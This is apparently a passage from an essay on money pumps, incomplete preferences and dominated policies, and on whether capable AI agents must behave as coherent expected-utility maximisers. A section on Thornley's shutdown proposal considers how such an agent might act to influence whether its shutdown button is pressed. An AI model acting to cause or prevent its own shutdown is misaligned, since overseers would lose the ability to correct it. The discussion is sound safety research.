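There is no uncertainty, so there is only one state, and keeping the egg strictly dominates the last policy. Yet her preferences allow her to follow it. She may give up the egg because she doesn't prefer A to B, and she may then take A− because she doesn't prefer B to A−. If she settled each choice by tossing a fair coin, she would lose a dollar for nothing a quarter of the time.

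The collector's preferences do not force her into this loss. She can keep the egg at the first choice or take the album at the second without going against any preference she has. The recruit with circular preferences, by contrast, had to accept each losing offer or go against what she preferred at that point. The collector's pump is therefore non-forcing, and a defender of incomplete preferences only has to explain how an agent might reliably avoid the one bad combination of choices.

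Gustafsson also has a forcing version, which relies on separability, as does his case against resolute choice. If only what can still happen matters, taking A− at the second choice can't be irrational, because the collector does not prefer the only alternative. But the two choices together are irrational, since they leave her worse off than she could have been. Gustafsson assumes that an irrational series must contain an irrational choice, so the first choice must be irrational. He concludes that she is rationally required to keep the egg whenever the alternative is a later choice between A− and B. He uses this requirement to build a pump in which every losing step is compulsory.

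Thornley replies that a prediction about AI systems needs a different premise, namely that a capable agent's choices never depend on options it has already passed up. A program with a memory can easily violate this premise, and it has a reason to if doing so saves it from losses.

### Thornley's rule

Thornley proposes that an agent never choose an option it likes less than one it has already turned down. Under this rule, a collector who has given up the egg will refuse the egg minus a dollar and take the album. She can still choose to keep the egg at the start, so the rule removes the dominated policy and leaves her the other two.

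The rule resembles resolute choice because the collector lets an earlier decision affect a later one. But a resolute agent with circular or Allais preferences sometimes has to carry out a plan when it would rather do something else, whereas the collector uses her history only to settle a choice that her preferences leave open.

Thornley argues that the rule never requires an agent to act against a preference, given three assumptions:

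- The agent's strict preferences are transitive.
- The agent knows in advance what trades it will be offered.
- The agent can predict its later choices and take them into account.

Suppose the agent has turned down X and must now choose between Y and Z. Suppose also that it prefers Y to Z, but the rule forbids Y because Y is worse than X, leaving only Z. By transitivity, Z is also worse than X. An agent that foresaw that both options would be worse than X would have taken X, so this situation can't arise.

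The rule against choosing anything worse than an option already turned down can leave an agent with no permitted choice if she is surprised. Suppose the collector gives up the egg, expecting to get the album, but a fire destroys the album and she has to choose between the egg minus $1 and the egg minus $2. Both are worse than the egg she turned down, so the rule forbids both. Thornley answers that an agent with poor foresight may well lose out, but because of its ignorance, not its preferences. An agent with complete preferences could have suffered the same loss.

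The rule also fails to prevent some losses, because it covers only options the agent has already turned down. An agent can lose by giving up the chance of a better option later. Suppose the second choice is between the album and the egg plus a dollar (A+). Keeping the egg at the first choice is now dominated, but the rule permits it because the collector has not yet turned anything down. In a comment on *Why Not Subagents?* (2023), by John Wentworth and David Lorell, Thornley gives a broader rule, which he calls Caprice after a similar rule of Brian Weatherson's. Under Caprice, the agent never makes a series of trades if another available series ends in something it prefers, and it chooses arbitrarily among the rest.

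Wentworth earlier suggested that an agent with gaps in its preferences should trade only when it strictly prefers the new option to what it has. This rule avoids the first pump but not the second.

| Rule | Egg, or a choice of album and egg less $1 | Egg, or a choice of album and egg plus $1 |
|---|---|---|
| Trade only for something preferred | Keeps the egg | Keeps the egg, which is dominated |
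| Never take less than something turned down | Egg or album | May keep the egg, which is dominated |
| Caprice | Egg or album | Album or egg plus $1 |

### Dynamic Strong Maximality

Petersen (2023), in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, develops a formal rule along the same lines and proves results about it. He calls it Dynamic Strong Maximality. At each choice point, the agent does the following:

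1. It lists the plans that are still available.
2. It crosses out every plan that it likes less than another plan on the list.
3. If it is indifferent between a remaining plan and one it has crossed out, it crosses out the remaining plan too.
4. Of the plans that are left, it rejects any that was strictly dominated at an earlier point.
5. It picks any plan that survives and takes the next step.

Suppose the collector has given up the egg and must now choose between the album and the egg less a dollar. The second and third steps rule out neither, because she can't compare them. The fourth step rules out the egg less a dollar, because keeping the egg was a better plan at the outset. If she is sensible from the start, she applies the same steps at the first choice and never intends to take the egg less a dollar.

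The third step matters only for preferences that are not fully transitive. Petersen assumes a condition weaker than transitivity, which he calls Suzumura consistency. It rules out cycles in which each option is at least as good as the next and at least one is strictly preferred to the next. The collector's preferences satisfy this condition, but the pizza diner's do not.

Petersen calls an agent unexploitable if no forcing money pump works on it, and opportunistic if it also avoids losses that its preferences merely permit, including missing gains it could have had for certain. He first shows that a Suzumura-consistent agent is unexploitable under certainty even if it never looks ahead, provided it chooses by the second and third steps alone. To be opportunistic, it must also plan.

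A naive agent follows whichever permitted plan looks best at each point. Under certainty, a naive agent that uses the full rule is opportunistic. Any plan it accepts now stays acceptable later, and any continuation it accepts later belongs to a plan it would have accepted at the start. It can therefore reach any of the best outcomes in the tree, but no others.

The result also holds for problems with chance events, but for naive agents only if the probability of an event does not depend on what the agent plans to do after it. Versions of Newcomb's problem in which a predictor reacts to the agent's later choice violate this condition. A sophisticated agent, which reasons backwards from its predicted later choices, does not need the condition. When several later options tie, it supposes in turn that it will choose each one, and compares the resulting plans. Petersen shows that the second and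 third steps of the rule would not protect such an agent on their own, but the full rule does. The result follows immediately for a resolute agent, because it never departs from a plan that was acceptable at the outset.

To handle uncertainty, Petersen represents the agent by one set of probabilities and a set of utility functions. The agent likes one plan at least as much as another only if the plan has at least as high an expected utility on every function in the set. His theorems therefore concern plans that are worse by the agent's own expectations, and they don't show whether the agent should form those expectations by averaging. Within that scope, they answer the first step of the coherence argument, because an agent with preferential gaps can't be represented as maximising expected utility, but if it uses this rule, it won't follow a dominated policy in any of the decision trees that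 the theorems cover.

### Wentworth and Lorell's contract

Wentworth and Lorell argue that an agent with gaps in its preferences can do better by closing them. Four years earlier, Wentworth had claimed the opposite, using the example of an agent that refuses to trade mushroom pizza for anchovy or anchovy for mushroom. In the new argument, David and John have to share one pizza, and each has his own utility for every topping.

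| Person | Cheese | Mushroom | Pepperoni | Anchovy | Sausage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| David | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| John | 0 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 4 |

Other people offer John and David swaps for their pizza, and each can veto any swap that he thinks makes it worse. As a pair, they prefer pepperoni to mushroom but have a preferential gap between anchovy and each of those. John vetoes swapping mushroom for anchovy, and David vetoes swapping anchovy for pepperoni. If those are the only swaps on offer, they stay with mushroom, although both would rather have pepperoni.

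John and David could sign a contract before any offers arrive. John would agree to accept anchovy in exchange for mushroom, and David would agree to accept pepperoni in exchange for anchovy. The pair would then have a complete ranking, from best to worst: sausage, pepperoni, anchovy, mushroom, cheese.

The contract could be unfair if one kind of offer came up much more often than the other. Suppose John and David expect 10 chances to swap mushroom for anchovy and 30 chances to swap anchovy for pepperoni. If both always accepted, David would give up a lot of anchovy. So they randomize the contract: John always accepts, while David has only a one-in-three chance of being bound to accept. On average, 10 pizzas change from mushroom to anchovy and 10 from anchovy to pepperoni. The number of anchovy pizzas stays the same, and 10 mushroom pizzas are in effect replaced by pepperoni, which each of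 them values at 1 more than mushroom.

Wentworth and Lorell say that the same trick works for any preferences that are "strongly incomplete", meaning that the agent prefers one option to a second but has no preference between either of them and a third. The egg plus a dollar, the egg and the album have this structure. If no three options have it, the agent's missing preferences behave like indifference, and a utility function can represent its preferences. They conclude that an agent that keeps improving itself by such contracts will stop only when it is a utility maximiser.

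They describe their argument as informal and list several problems with it:

- The two people never think ahead when they trade, yet they sign a contract for the sake of future trades.
- A topping can be worth having because someone will later swap it for a better one, so its value changes with time and information.
- People who disagree about which offers are likely may find no contract that suits them both.

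Thornley presses the first of these in the comments. An agent that looks ahead and follows Caprice will already take anchovy for mushroom if it knows it can then get pepperoni, so a contract adds nothing. An agent that doesn't look ahead will never learn that it could have had pepperoni, so its loss gives it no reason to change. The argument does apply if something else, such as a designer or a training process, looks ahead and sets the preferences of an agent that doesn't, but that still wouldn't show that a capable agent will complete its own preferences.

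Even a designer may gain nothing. Thornley imagines an agent without foresight that has to choose between A and B, and will choose A with probability *p*. There is a 50% chance that B would have led to A+, in which case choosing A is dominated, and a 50% chance that A would have led to B+, in which case choosing B is. The chance of a dominated choice is

0.5*p* + 0.5(1 − *p*) = 0.5

whatever *p* is, so the designer can't reduce it by giving the agent a fixed preference. If the first possibility had a 60% chance, always choosing B would lower the risk, but only to 40%. To lower it further, the designer would have to give the agent foresight, and then Caprice would do the job.

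Wentworth answered that foresight is not enough, because agents seldom know which trades they will be offered, and that small decision trees are a poor model of the world. Thornley responded that an agent can include this uncertainty in the tree as a chance event, with a probability for each possible offer, and choose between the resulting gambles. Petersen's theorems support Thornley on this point, because they apply to trees with any number of choices or chance events.

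### Two trades and a hidden weight

A smaller example shows which part of Wentworth and Lorell's argument still holds when the agent plans ahead. Suppose an agent judges options by two standards and prefers one option to another only if it is at least as good on both and better on one. It will be offered one of two trades, with equal probability. The first is worth +3 on the first standard and −1 on the second, written (+3, −1), and the second trade is worth (−1, +3). Refusing is worth (0, 0). The agent has a gap between accepting and refusing each trade.

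| Policy | Expected value on each standard | Weighted sum, with weight *w* on the first standard |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse either trade | (0, 0) | 0 |
| Accept only the first | (1.5, −0.5) | 2*w* − 0.5 |
| Accept only the second | (−0.5, 1.5) | 1.5 − 2*w* |
| Accept either trade | (1, 1) | 1 |

An agent that considers each trade alone may refuse whichever it is offered, and then gets (0, 0). If it compares whole policies, it will see that accepting whichever trade it is offered is better on both standards. The other three policies are undominated, and each maximises a weighted sum. Accepting only the first trade is best if *w* is at least 3/4, accepting only the second is best if *w* is at most 1/4, and accepting whichever is offered is best for any weight in between, so refusing both is never best. This is the theorem about undominated policies, with the two standards in place of two states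 and the weights in place of a prior.

A wide range of weights fits the agent's policy in this problem, but adding more possible trades would narrow the range. Suppose the agent will be offered one of four equally likely trades, which each cost 1 on the second standard and gain 1, 2, 3 or 4 on the first. A policy that accepted the gain of 2 and refused the gain of 3 would be dominated by one that did the reverse. So every undominated policy has a cut-off, accepting the gains above it and refusing those below. If the agent accepts a gain of 3 and refuses a gain of 2, it acts as if *w* were between 1/4 and 1/3. With enough different trades, the agent would look as though it had a single exchange rate between the two standards, like the hospital administrator's price for a life.

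The example does assume that the agent averages over which trade will turn up. If the first one does, accepting it yields (+3, −1) and refusing it yields (0, 0), and the agent prefers neither. The same is true if the second one turns up. So refusing both is not dominated state by state. (If both trades were certain to come, one after the other, accepting them would be worth (2, 2), and no averaging would be necessary.)

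An agent with incomplete preferences might doubt that she should average over possible outcomes. Suppose a coin toss decides which of two closed boxes holds the egg and which holds the album, and someone then adds a dollar to the left box. However the coin landed, the collector has no preference between the contents of the two boxes. But the left box gives her an even chance of the egg or the album with a dollar added, and the right box gives her the same chances without the dollar. If she compares overall chances, she will take the left box, but if she compares the boxes state by state, she may take either. For agents like her, Bales and colleagues defend Competitiveness, a condition weaker than the usual dominance principle, and reject a rival theory, prospectism, because it conflicts with that condition.

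Petersen's agent does average, separately for each utility function, so it will not refuse both trades. The policy it picks will maximise some weighted sum of those functions.

### Do the gaps close over time?

Petersen calls this worry trammelling. An agent that avoids dominated plans might, over many choices, come to act exactly as if its preferences were complete. He replies by distinguishing what an agent may do, what it must do and what it actually does. In the example with two trades, three policies were permissible at the outset and none was mandatory, and the agent followed one of them. Its behaviour now fits a particular weight, but this does not mean that the agent had that weight all along or has since adopted it.

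He compares the agent to a hungry and thirsty mule that can't compare a bale of hay with a bucket of water, each five metres away in a different direction. Once the mule starts walking towards the hay, anyone can predict where it will end up, but it still has no preference for hay.

One of his examples makes the distinction exact. The collector first chooses between an egg and an album plus a dollar, and then between an egg plus a dollar and an album. She keeps both things she picks. Taking the plain egg and then the plain album is dominated, because the opposite choices would give her the same things and two dollars more. The other three plans are permissible:

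| First choice | Second choice | A complete ranking that fits |
|---|---|---|
| Egg | Egg plus $1 | Prefers eggs |
| Album plus $1 | Egg plus $1 | Prefers whichever comes with the dollar |
| Album plus $1 | Album | Prefers albums |

Each of these plans fits some complete ranking, but no single complete ranking permits all three. If she may take the egg over the album plus a dollar, she must like the egg at least as much. She must then strictly prefer the egg plus a dollar to the plain album, which rules out the last plan. Anyone who wants to know everything the collector might do therefore has to describe her preferences as incomplete.

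Things are different if the agent has not thought of some of the options it will face. Suppose the collector chooses the album over the egg, believing the matter is settled, and someone unexpectedly offers her the egg less a dollar in exchange for the album. She has no preference between the album and the egg less a dollar, but she has to refuse because she could have had the egg without losing the dollar. Her earlier choice has closed a gap in her preferences, since she must now choose as if she preferred the album. Petersen proves that this never happens if the unexpected options only rearrange outcomes she already knew about. If they bring new outcomes, he gives a limit on how much can close.

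To state the limit, he sorts outcomes into classes so that the agent can compare any two outcomes in the same class but no two in different classes. For instance, one class might hold the egg with various sums of money, and another the album with various sums. No matter how the tree grows, the agent's choice between the best outcomes of each class remains arbitrary, so the number of outcomes it chooses between arbitrarily never falls below the number of classes.

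The sorting works only if comparability is transitive, and in many natural cases it isn't. The collector may have no preference between the egg and the album but prefer the egg plus a million dollars to both. The egg plus a million would then have to be in the same class as each of them, but the egg and the album can't be in the same class. The shared pizza has the same structure, because sausage is better than both mushroom and anchovy. So the limit protects only gaps that no sum of money or other improvement can bridge, and it does not cover the preferences in Wentworth and Lorell's own example. The proof also leaves out chance events.

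In a comment on Petersen's post, Wentworth objects that this approach "just frontloads all the trammelling". The agent picks a plan at the start and then behaves as though it had complete preferences that fit the plan. He thinks it doesn't matter that nobody could have predicted which plan it would pick.

Wentworth's reason is how Thornley wants to use gaps. The shutdown problem is to design an AI agent that shuts down when someone presses a button, doesn't try to cause or prevent the press, and otherwise does its work well. Thornley proposes to give the agent gaps between futures in which it is shut down at different times, so that it won't give up anything to move from one to another. Wentworth fears that the agent would choose arbitrarily between a plan in which the button gets pressed and a plan in which it doesn't, then actively carry out whichever it chose. He says the agent's behavior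 after it has chosen is therefore what matters for this purpose.

Petersen agrees that having several permissible plans is not enough. He says that Thornley's proposal adds conditions on how the agent chooses under uncertainty. In his account, the gaps in the agent's preferences are meant to make those conditions possible, because an agent that strictly preferred one time of shutdown would have a reason to make shutdown at that time more likely. But he had not yet worked out formally how an agent would behave if it satisfied both those conditions and his own rule.

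Another commenter described a case in which such an agent has A and can trade it for B, then B for A+. If A and A+ are futures in which nobody presses the button and B is one in which somebody does, the agent must either pass up a certain gain or be willing to trade A for B to get it. Petersen's rule lets the agent finish with B or A+, but not with A. He considers this harmless because the rule requires neither outcome. The commenter thinks it shows that the agent will sometimes act to influence the button.

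Thornley and Petersen make a good case that an agent with incomplete preferences doesn't have to follow a dominated policy in any situation, which answers the question raised by the coherence argument. Wentworth asks whether anyone watching an agent that avoids dominated policies could tell that its preferences were incomplete. An observer who sees a single run of a single plan often can't, as the collector's three plans and the example with two trades illustrate. Bales suspects that the money pump for completeness succeeds if only behaviour matters. A reader of the exchange between Petersen and Wentworth concluded from the observer's difficulty that if an agent with complete preferences could have produced the behaviour, a designer who wants safer behaviour gains nothing from incompleteness. But an agent that could have followed any of three plans may follow a different one next time, or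 another copy of it may, and an observer who had fitted a complete ranking to the first run would then make the wrong prediction.

It is also unclear whether an agent would keep its gaps. Wentworth suggested that an agent following Caprice completes its preferences bit by bit as it turns options down. Thornley agreed, but said that it would finish only after facing a wide enough range of options, which might take a very long time or never happen. He was more troubled by the possibility that an agent would not try to protect its gaps. An agent has a reason to protect a strict preference, since losing it would lead to choices the agent now dislikes. It does not seem to have the same reason to protect a gap, because closing the gap either way would only lead it to choose something it already has no objection to. Researchers have since trained simple agents to have gaps, but Thornley had not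 found a way to make a capable agent want to keep them.

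## Whether pursuing goals well requires avoiding dominated policies

An agent that plans ahead can avoid dominated policies even if its preferences are incomplete. But it may not need to avoid all of them to pursue its goals well.

| Policy | State 1 | State 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Steady | 100 | 100 |
| Near miss | 99 | 99 |
| Gamble | 101 | 0 |

Steady strictly dominates Near miss, yet Near miss is within 2 of the best available result in every state. Nothing dominates Gamble, because no other policy or mixture yields 101 in state 1, but Gamble yields 0 in state 2.

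If state 1 has probability *p*, Gamble has an expected utility of 101*p*, which exceeds the 99 from Near miss only if *p* is above 99/101, or about 98%. An agent that gives state 2 a probability of 5% should expect about 96 from Gamble, so if it had to choose between the two, it would do better with Near miss, the dominated policy.

If a policy is dominated, a better one is available, but the improvement may be tiny. If Steady were no longer available, Near miss would become undominated without achieving any more than before.

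So being undominated is different from being optimal under the agent's prior or being effective. In the loose sense that matters for predicting what capable agents will do, a policy is effective if it comes close to the best attainable result in most situations the agent is likely to face. Near miss is effective even though it is dominated. Gamble is undominated, but it is effective only if state 2 is very unlikely.

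With finitely many states, an agent must avoid strictly dominated policies to be optimal. *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, a mathematical account of an ideal learning agent, similarly treats Pareto optimality as necessary for an agent that aims to be optimal. A policy is Pareto optimal if no other policy weakly dominates it. The paper adds that in practice a large gain in many environments may be worth a small loss in a few. Replacing Gamble with Steady, for example, loses 1 in state 1 but gains 100 in state 2. Omohundro made the stronger claim that an agent needs a certain form of reasoning to be effective.

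### Optimisation and cheap improvements

In Arbital's essay on optimised agents, Yudkowsky argues that any optimisation strong and general enough to produce an advanced agent will remove behaviour that is clearly worse than some easily computed alternative. His case for expecting capable agents to avoid dominated policies therefore depends on how easy it is to find a better policy.

The word "cheaply" matters because no real agent can be perfectly consistent. Yudkowsky gives the example of a mathematical theorem A and a lemma B that makes A much easier to prove. An agent asked about A alone might give it a probability of 30%. If it is later asked whether A and B are both true, it might think of the proof and answer 60%. These answers are inconsistent, because A and B together can't be more probable than A alone, and the agent received no new evidence between the questions. To avoid this,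 it would have had to think of every helpful lemma before answering the first question.

Yudkowsky therefore limits his prediction to flaws that people could name in advance and that are large enough for them to care about, since these probably do enough damage to be worth fixing. He allows several exceptions besides undiscovered theories and unusual mind designs:

- The flaw may do no damage, so that removing it is not worth even a small amount of computation.
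- The optimisation process may produce great ability but overlook a particular flaw. The agent's own attempts at self-improvement would then have to overlook it too.
- Developers may get a powerful system by running fixed algorithms on a great deal of computing power, while preventing it from modifying itself or building other agents.

Because of these exceptions, he says that a method for building AI safely should not rest on the prediction without further safeguards.

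The argument gives good reason to expect an agent to move from Near miss to Steady if the move takes little effort. But the same pressure would push an agent away from Gamble much more strongly if state 2 came up at all often. Optimisation responds to the size and frequency of losses, whether or not they come from dominated policies.

### Three routes to correction

Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, describes three ways in which the threat of loss could make AI systems more consistent:

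- The agent itself has an incentive to reform its preferences.
- The people or selection procedures that produce the agent have an incentive to make it more consistent.
- Consistent agents have an advantage when they compete with inconsistent ones.

In one of Grace's examples, an assistant program buys its user a gym membership for $5 a week. It accepts an upgrade to a $7 membership that adds morning classes, then takes a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evenings. The user now pays $6 a week for a membership that does not include mornings. Grace supposes that the program wants its user to have a membership, a better membership and more money, but that it weighs these aims differently in different comparisons. Since the program prefers money to nothing, it has a reason to change its overall policy. If it can't, its makers and users have the same reason to change it.

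An agent's makers may also correct it even if it is perfectly consistent. Grace imagines an AI that values red balls more on Tuesdays than on other days. Its user refuses to buy a red ball for $13, and then the AI buys one for $15 because it is Tuesday. The AI has no reason of its own to change, but it and its user together could have done better.

Grace doesn't know how strong these incentives are, but they were evidently not strong enough to make people consistent over hundreds of thousands of years. She is also unsure whether a truly inconsistent agent should, by its own standards, want to reform.

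Game theorists have studied the effect of competition in models where a large population plays a game repeatedly and strategies that pay well tend to spread. Under some rules of change, such as always switching to the best available strategy, strictly dominated strategies die out. But Hofbauer and Sandholm (2011), in *Survival of dominated strategies under evolutionary dynamics*, proved that they survive in some games under any rule that meets four mild conditions:

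- Small changes in payoffs or in the mix of strategies cause only small changes in how fast each strategy spreads.
- Away from equilibrium, strategies that pay better tend to grow faster.
- The population does not settle down while anyone could do better by switching.
- If an unused strategy becomes the best reply, some players take it up.

Their example is a version of rock-paper-scissors in which a win scores 1, a loss scores −2 and a draw scores 0. They add a fourth strategy, a "feeble twin" of scissors, which scores *d* less than scissors against every opponent and is therefore strictly dominated. From time to time, each player may switch to any strategy that currently scores higher than their own. The mix of strategies in the population never settles. When paper is common, scissors and the twin both score higher than paper, so some paper players switch to the twin. The twin's share of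 the population keeps returning to at least 10% even when *d* is 0.31, and to at least 1% when *d* is 0.66.

Under the standard model of imitation, in which players only copy successful opponents, the twin dies out because its share always shrinks relative to that of scissors. This result is fragile. In a similar game where a loss has a payoff of −1.1, the twin survived when Hofbauer and Sandholm combined nine parts copying with one part direct switching. Mertikopoulos and Viossat (2022), in *Survival of dominated strategies under imitation dynamics*, found that the twin can survive under copying alone if players are more inclined to copy rare strategies, or common ones.

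The players in these models compare strategies only by their current payoffs and never check whether one strategy would always have a higher payoff than another. Hofbauer and Sandholm would not expect players to use a strategy they knew was dominated, but they warn against assuming that players can recognise one in large, complicated games. Competition may therefore leave a dominated policy in place until an agent or its designer can identify it.

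### A consistent board with circular preferences

Bales doubts that full immunity to exploitation is worth what it requires, and begins with organisations that survive strong competition despite being exploitable. Suppose Alice, Bob and Carol sit on a company's board and have to choose between X, Y and Z.

| Director | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | Z | X | Y |
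| Bob | X | Y | Z |
| Carol | Y | Z | X |

Each director has a consistent ranking, but the board's preferences go in a circle because Alice and Bob outvote Carol to prefer X to Y, Bob and Carol outvote Alice to prefer Y to Z, and Carol and Alice outvote Bob to prefer Z to X.

Suppose X, Y and Z are three sites for a warehouse, the company has chosen X, and a broker charges £1,000 for each change of site. If the directors consider each offer by itself and think a better site is worth the fee, Alice and Carol will vote to replace X with Z. Bob and Carol will then vote to replace Z with Y, and Alice and Bob will vote to replace Y with X. The company ends up back at X and £3,000 poorer, and all three directors would rather have refused every change.

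Many company boards nevertheless decide by majority vote. Bales infers that these losses are rarely serious in practice, or that the benefits of voting outweigh them. He makes a similar point about democracies, where successive governments may prefer X to Y, then Y to Z, then Z to X.

He considers this evidence suggestive at best. A board can protect itself from the broker by refusing to reopen a decision, even though its majorities remain circular. So companies' success may show that they have found easy ways to avoid such losses, not that the losses would be harmless.

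### Which losses consistency prevents

Bales argues that an agent gains nothing from immunity to purely hypothetical exploitation. To profit from a flaw, an adversary must know about the agent's preferences, want to exploit them and have the means to do so. If the flaw concerns a rare mineral, for example, the adversary needs some of the mineral to trade. Ordinary events could also lead an agent through a losing series of choices, but this gives the agent a reason to fix only the flaws that are likely to come up.

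A small flaw becomes serious if someone can exploit it repeatedly. An agent that loses 1% of its remaining resources each round will have about 37% of its original resources after 100 rounds. Chance seldom produces the same losing series of offers a hundred times, but an adversary might. *Agency and Coherence* contrasts lifeless matter, which produces traps only at random, with coherent agents, which will seek out incoherent ones and exploit them. It adds that machine-learning models face less pressure to become coherent because developers generally train them in isolation.

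Whether exploiters can profit also depends on whether they compete with one another. In *Safety in Markets*, Laibson and Yariv (2007) modelled consumers with non-standard preferences and arbitrary beliefs about their own future behaviour. They showed that competition protects these consumers from many forms of exploitation, although a monopolist could exploit them. If one waiter tried to charge the pizza diner a penny for her swaps, another could win her business by charging less. An agent with circular preferences may therefore be fairly safe in a busy market but vulnerable when it must deal with a single supplier.

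Most exploitation in ordinary life doesn't depend on inconsistent preferences. Bales points out that exploitative employers rely on economic power or violence, fraudsters on false information, and successful investors on knowing more than the people they trade with. Nations threaten one another with military force. An agent that maximises expected utility is vulnerable to all of these methods, so an adversary who found no circular preferences to exploit could use one of them instead.

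### What consistency costs

Making an agent consistent takes effort that could have improved it in other ways. Bales suggests that teaching an AI system to reason about finance might protect it from losses better than training it to be consistent. This objection would weaken if developers had enough resources to make every worthwhile improvement, but he doubts they will.

Consistency may also become harder as an agent grows more sophisticated, because it can distinguish more outcomes. An agent that distinguishes 10 outcomes has 120 sets of three in which its preferences could form a cycle, while one that distinguishes 100 has 161,700.

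Another drawback arises when the agent itself does the optimising. Suppose an AI prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and is designing its successor. It could make the successor consistent by having it rank A first, B second and C third. The successor would then pay to replace C with A. But the original AI prefers C to A, so it would see this as paying to make things worse. Any other strict ranking would also reverse at least one of the original preferences. A successor that was indifferent between all three would never pay for such a change, but it would also pass up changes that the original would have paid for.

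Bales's argument assumes that the AI cares about what happens, not who brings it about. It shows that the AI has a reason not to build a successor with consistent preferences. Other reasons may outweigh this one, since a successor with the AI's circular preferences could pay for a series of trades that leaves it back where it started. But the AI could also build a successor that keeps the circular preferences and refuses any series of trades that would leave it worse off, as Ahmed's self-regulating agent does.

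### When finding the improvement costs too much

Thinking uses some of an agent's limited time and computing power. Suppose an agent is following Near miss, worth (99, 99), and has not yet identified Steady. A search would certainly find Steady but would use resources worth 2 units of utility. Searching and then switching is worth (98, 98), so the agent does better in both states by not searching.

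More generally, if a search costs *c* and has a probability *q* of finding an improvement worth *g*, it pays only when

*q* × *g* > *c*.

The agent has to estimate *q* and *g* before it has found anything, and making the estimate also takes effort.

The hospital administrator's budget shows how lopsided this comparison can be. Suppose Robert is choosing among 200 programmes, each of which he must fund in full or not at all, and none of which would save more than 5 people. He ranks them by lives saved per dollar, funds them in order until he reaches one he can't afford, and saves 1,000 people. If he could spend the leftover money on part of the next programme, he would save as many people as the budget allows, and that part would save fewer than 5 more. So even the best choice of programmes would save fewer than 5 more people than his, an improvement of less than half a percent.

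Some other combination may still save one or two more people. Since there is no uncertainty, that combination would strictly dominate Robert's choice. But there are 2²⁰⁰ (about 10⁶⁰) combinations. Good methods solve many problems of this kind, but no known method quickly finds the best combination for every large list. Robert can know that his choice is within half a percent of the best result without knowing whether it is dominated. If the search would take a year of staff time that could otherwise save more than 4 people, he should leave the question open.

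Satisfying the axioms can even make an agent less effective. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) report a 2022 result by Camara about the computing time that consistent choice requires. An agent can compute consistent choices in polynomial time for some simple kinds of utility function, but not for a large class of others. For those, the agent can either approximately maximise its utility and accept some inconsistency, or satisfy the axioms and give up even approximate success by its original utility function. An agent that cares about results therefore has good reason to accept the inconsistency.

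The coherence argument requires an agent only to behave as if it maximised expected utility, but Bales reports the objection that any agent that always did so would, in some fashion, have solved the intractable problem. He does not think intractability is decisive, however. An agent can feasibly maximise expected utility if it uses a coarse enough description of the world, though it then has to ignore some detail. A feasible method may also come close to maximising, in which case expected-utility theory would still describe the agent fairly well.

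### Whether counting the cost of thinking empties the test

A defender of the dominance test could reply that a policy should include the agent's thinking as well as its outward actions. Staying with Near miss is then worth (99, 99) and searching for Steady is worth (98, 98), so the agent was right to stay and did not follow a dominated policy. Robert's choice of programmes passes the test for the same reason.

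The reply works only if we exclude the policy of following Steady without searching first, which is still worth (100, 100). The agent is physically able to carry out this policy but does not know that it should. If everything an agent could physically do counts as available, almost every real agent follows a dominated policy, because it could have reached the same answers by luck, without the thinking. But if only the policies an agent considers count as available, it can avoid dominated policies by considering only the one it follows. Even the pizza diner would meet this standard if it never occurred to her to refuse all three swaps.

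We could instead represent the agent's ignorance by adding states. If the agent can't rule out that an untried policy is worthless, we can add a state in which it is, and the untried policy then no longer dominates the current one. But if we add enough states, the test no longer rules out any policy. In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Leike and Hutter (2015) proved that if every environment whose responses a computer program could generate counts as a state, then every policy is Pareto optimal, so no policy weakly dominates another.

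The proof, as *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) describes it, gives each policy a set of "buddy environments" that reward it and punish the others. Suppose a rival policy first acts differently after some history. One of the buddy environments produces that history, and from then on it gives the original policy full reward and the rival none. The rival therefore doesn't dominate the original policy, however well the rival does elsewhere. The proof works for any policy, even one that ignores its observations and always takes the same action.

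Requiring the agent to maximise expected reward doesn't exclude these policies either, unless we also constrain its prior. Leike and Hutter show how to construct a prior that makes an agent follow any chosen computable policy. The prior gives some probability to every environment in the class, but a very high probability to one in which any departure from the policy leads to zero reward for ever. The agent keeps to the policy as long as it expects more than a small minimum reward from doing so, because it believes that departing would very likely forfeit all future reward.

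The test is informative only if the list of states leaves out possibilities the agent has no reason to take seriously and the list of policies is limited to those the agent could reasonably have found. The limit on policies comes from Yudkowsky's phrase about cheaply computable alternatives. An agent fails this version of the test if it could have found a better policy with less effort than the improvement was worth. The pizza diner fails because she could have noticed the circle with almost no effort. Robert passes if the search would take more effort than the possible improvement is worth.

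This version measures how well an agent uses its computing power, which is close to the "resource-rational" analysis that Zhi-Xuan and colleagues recommend. Agents can meet it to different degrees. As thinking takes up a smaller share of an agent's resources, more improvements become worth finding, so a more powerful agent should miss fewer of them in any given problem. But it may also take on harder problems, where improvements are more difficult to find.

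### Pressure in common and adversarial situations

Bales accepts a weaker claim than the one he criticises, namely that optimisation will probably push advanced AI systems towards being immune to exploitation, especially in situations they are likely to encounter, and most of all where exploitation is a serious risk. Since developers optimise a machine-learning system in a training environment, he expects any consistency to appear mainly in similar environments. Because people can exploit certain flaws, a system might also be consistent in most of its dealings with them but inconsistent elsewhere.

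This is compatible with most of what Yudkowsky predicts, since Bales's reasons for leaving a flaw in place are weakest when the flaw is large and easy to find. Yudkowsky and Bales differ more over what to assume when nobody can point to a particular flaw. Yudkowsky would then have people reason about an advanced agent as if it were coherent, while Bales would treat expected-utility theory as one imperfect model among several. On Bales's view, a trading program that faces skilled rivals every day is unlikely to have circular preferences among the shares it trades, but it could easily have them among pizza toppings.

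## Dominated choices observed in people and AI systems

Yudkowsky and Bales would both be surprised if a capable agent kept a flaw that hurt its results and was easy to find. Health insurance in the United States provides a test in people, because employees often choose between a plan with a low deductible and one with a high deductible. The deductible is the amount a person pays in medical bills before the insurer starts to pay. Suppose the low-deductible plan costs $2,400 a year with a $500 deductible, the high-deductible plan costs $1,000 a year with a $1,500 deductible, and each pays everything above its deductible.

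| Medical bills in the year | Total cost, low deductible | Total cost, high deductible |
|---|---|---|
| None | $2,400 | $1,000 |
| $500 | $2,900 | $1,500 |
| $1,500 or more | $2,900 | $2,500 |

The low-deductible plan costs more in every state, so for an employee who cares only about money, the other plan strictly dominates it.

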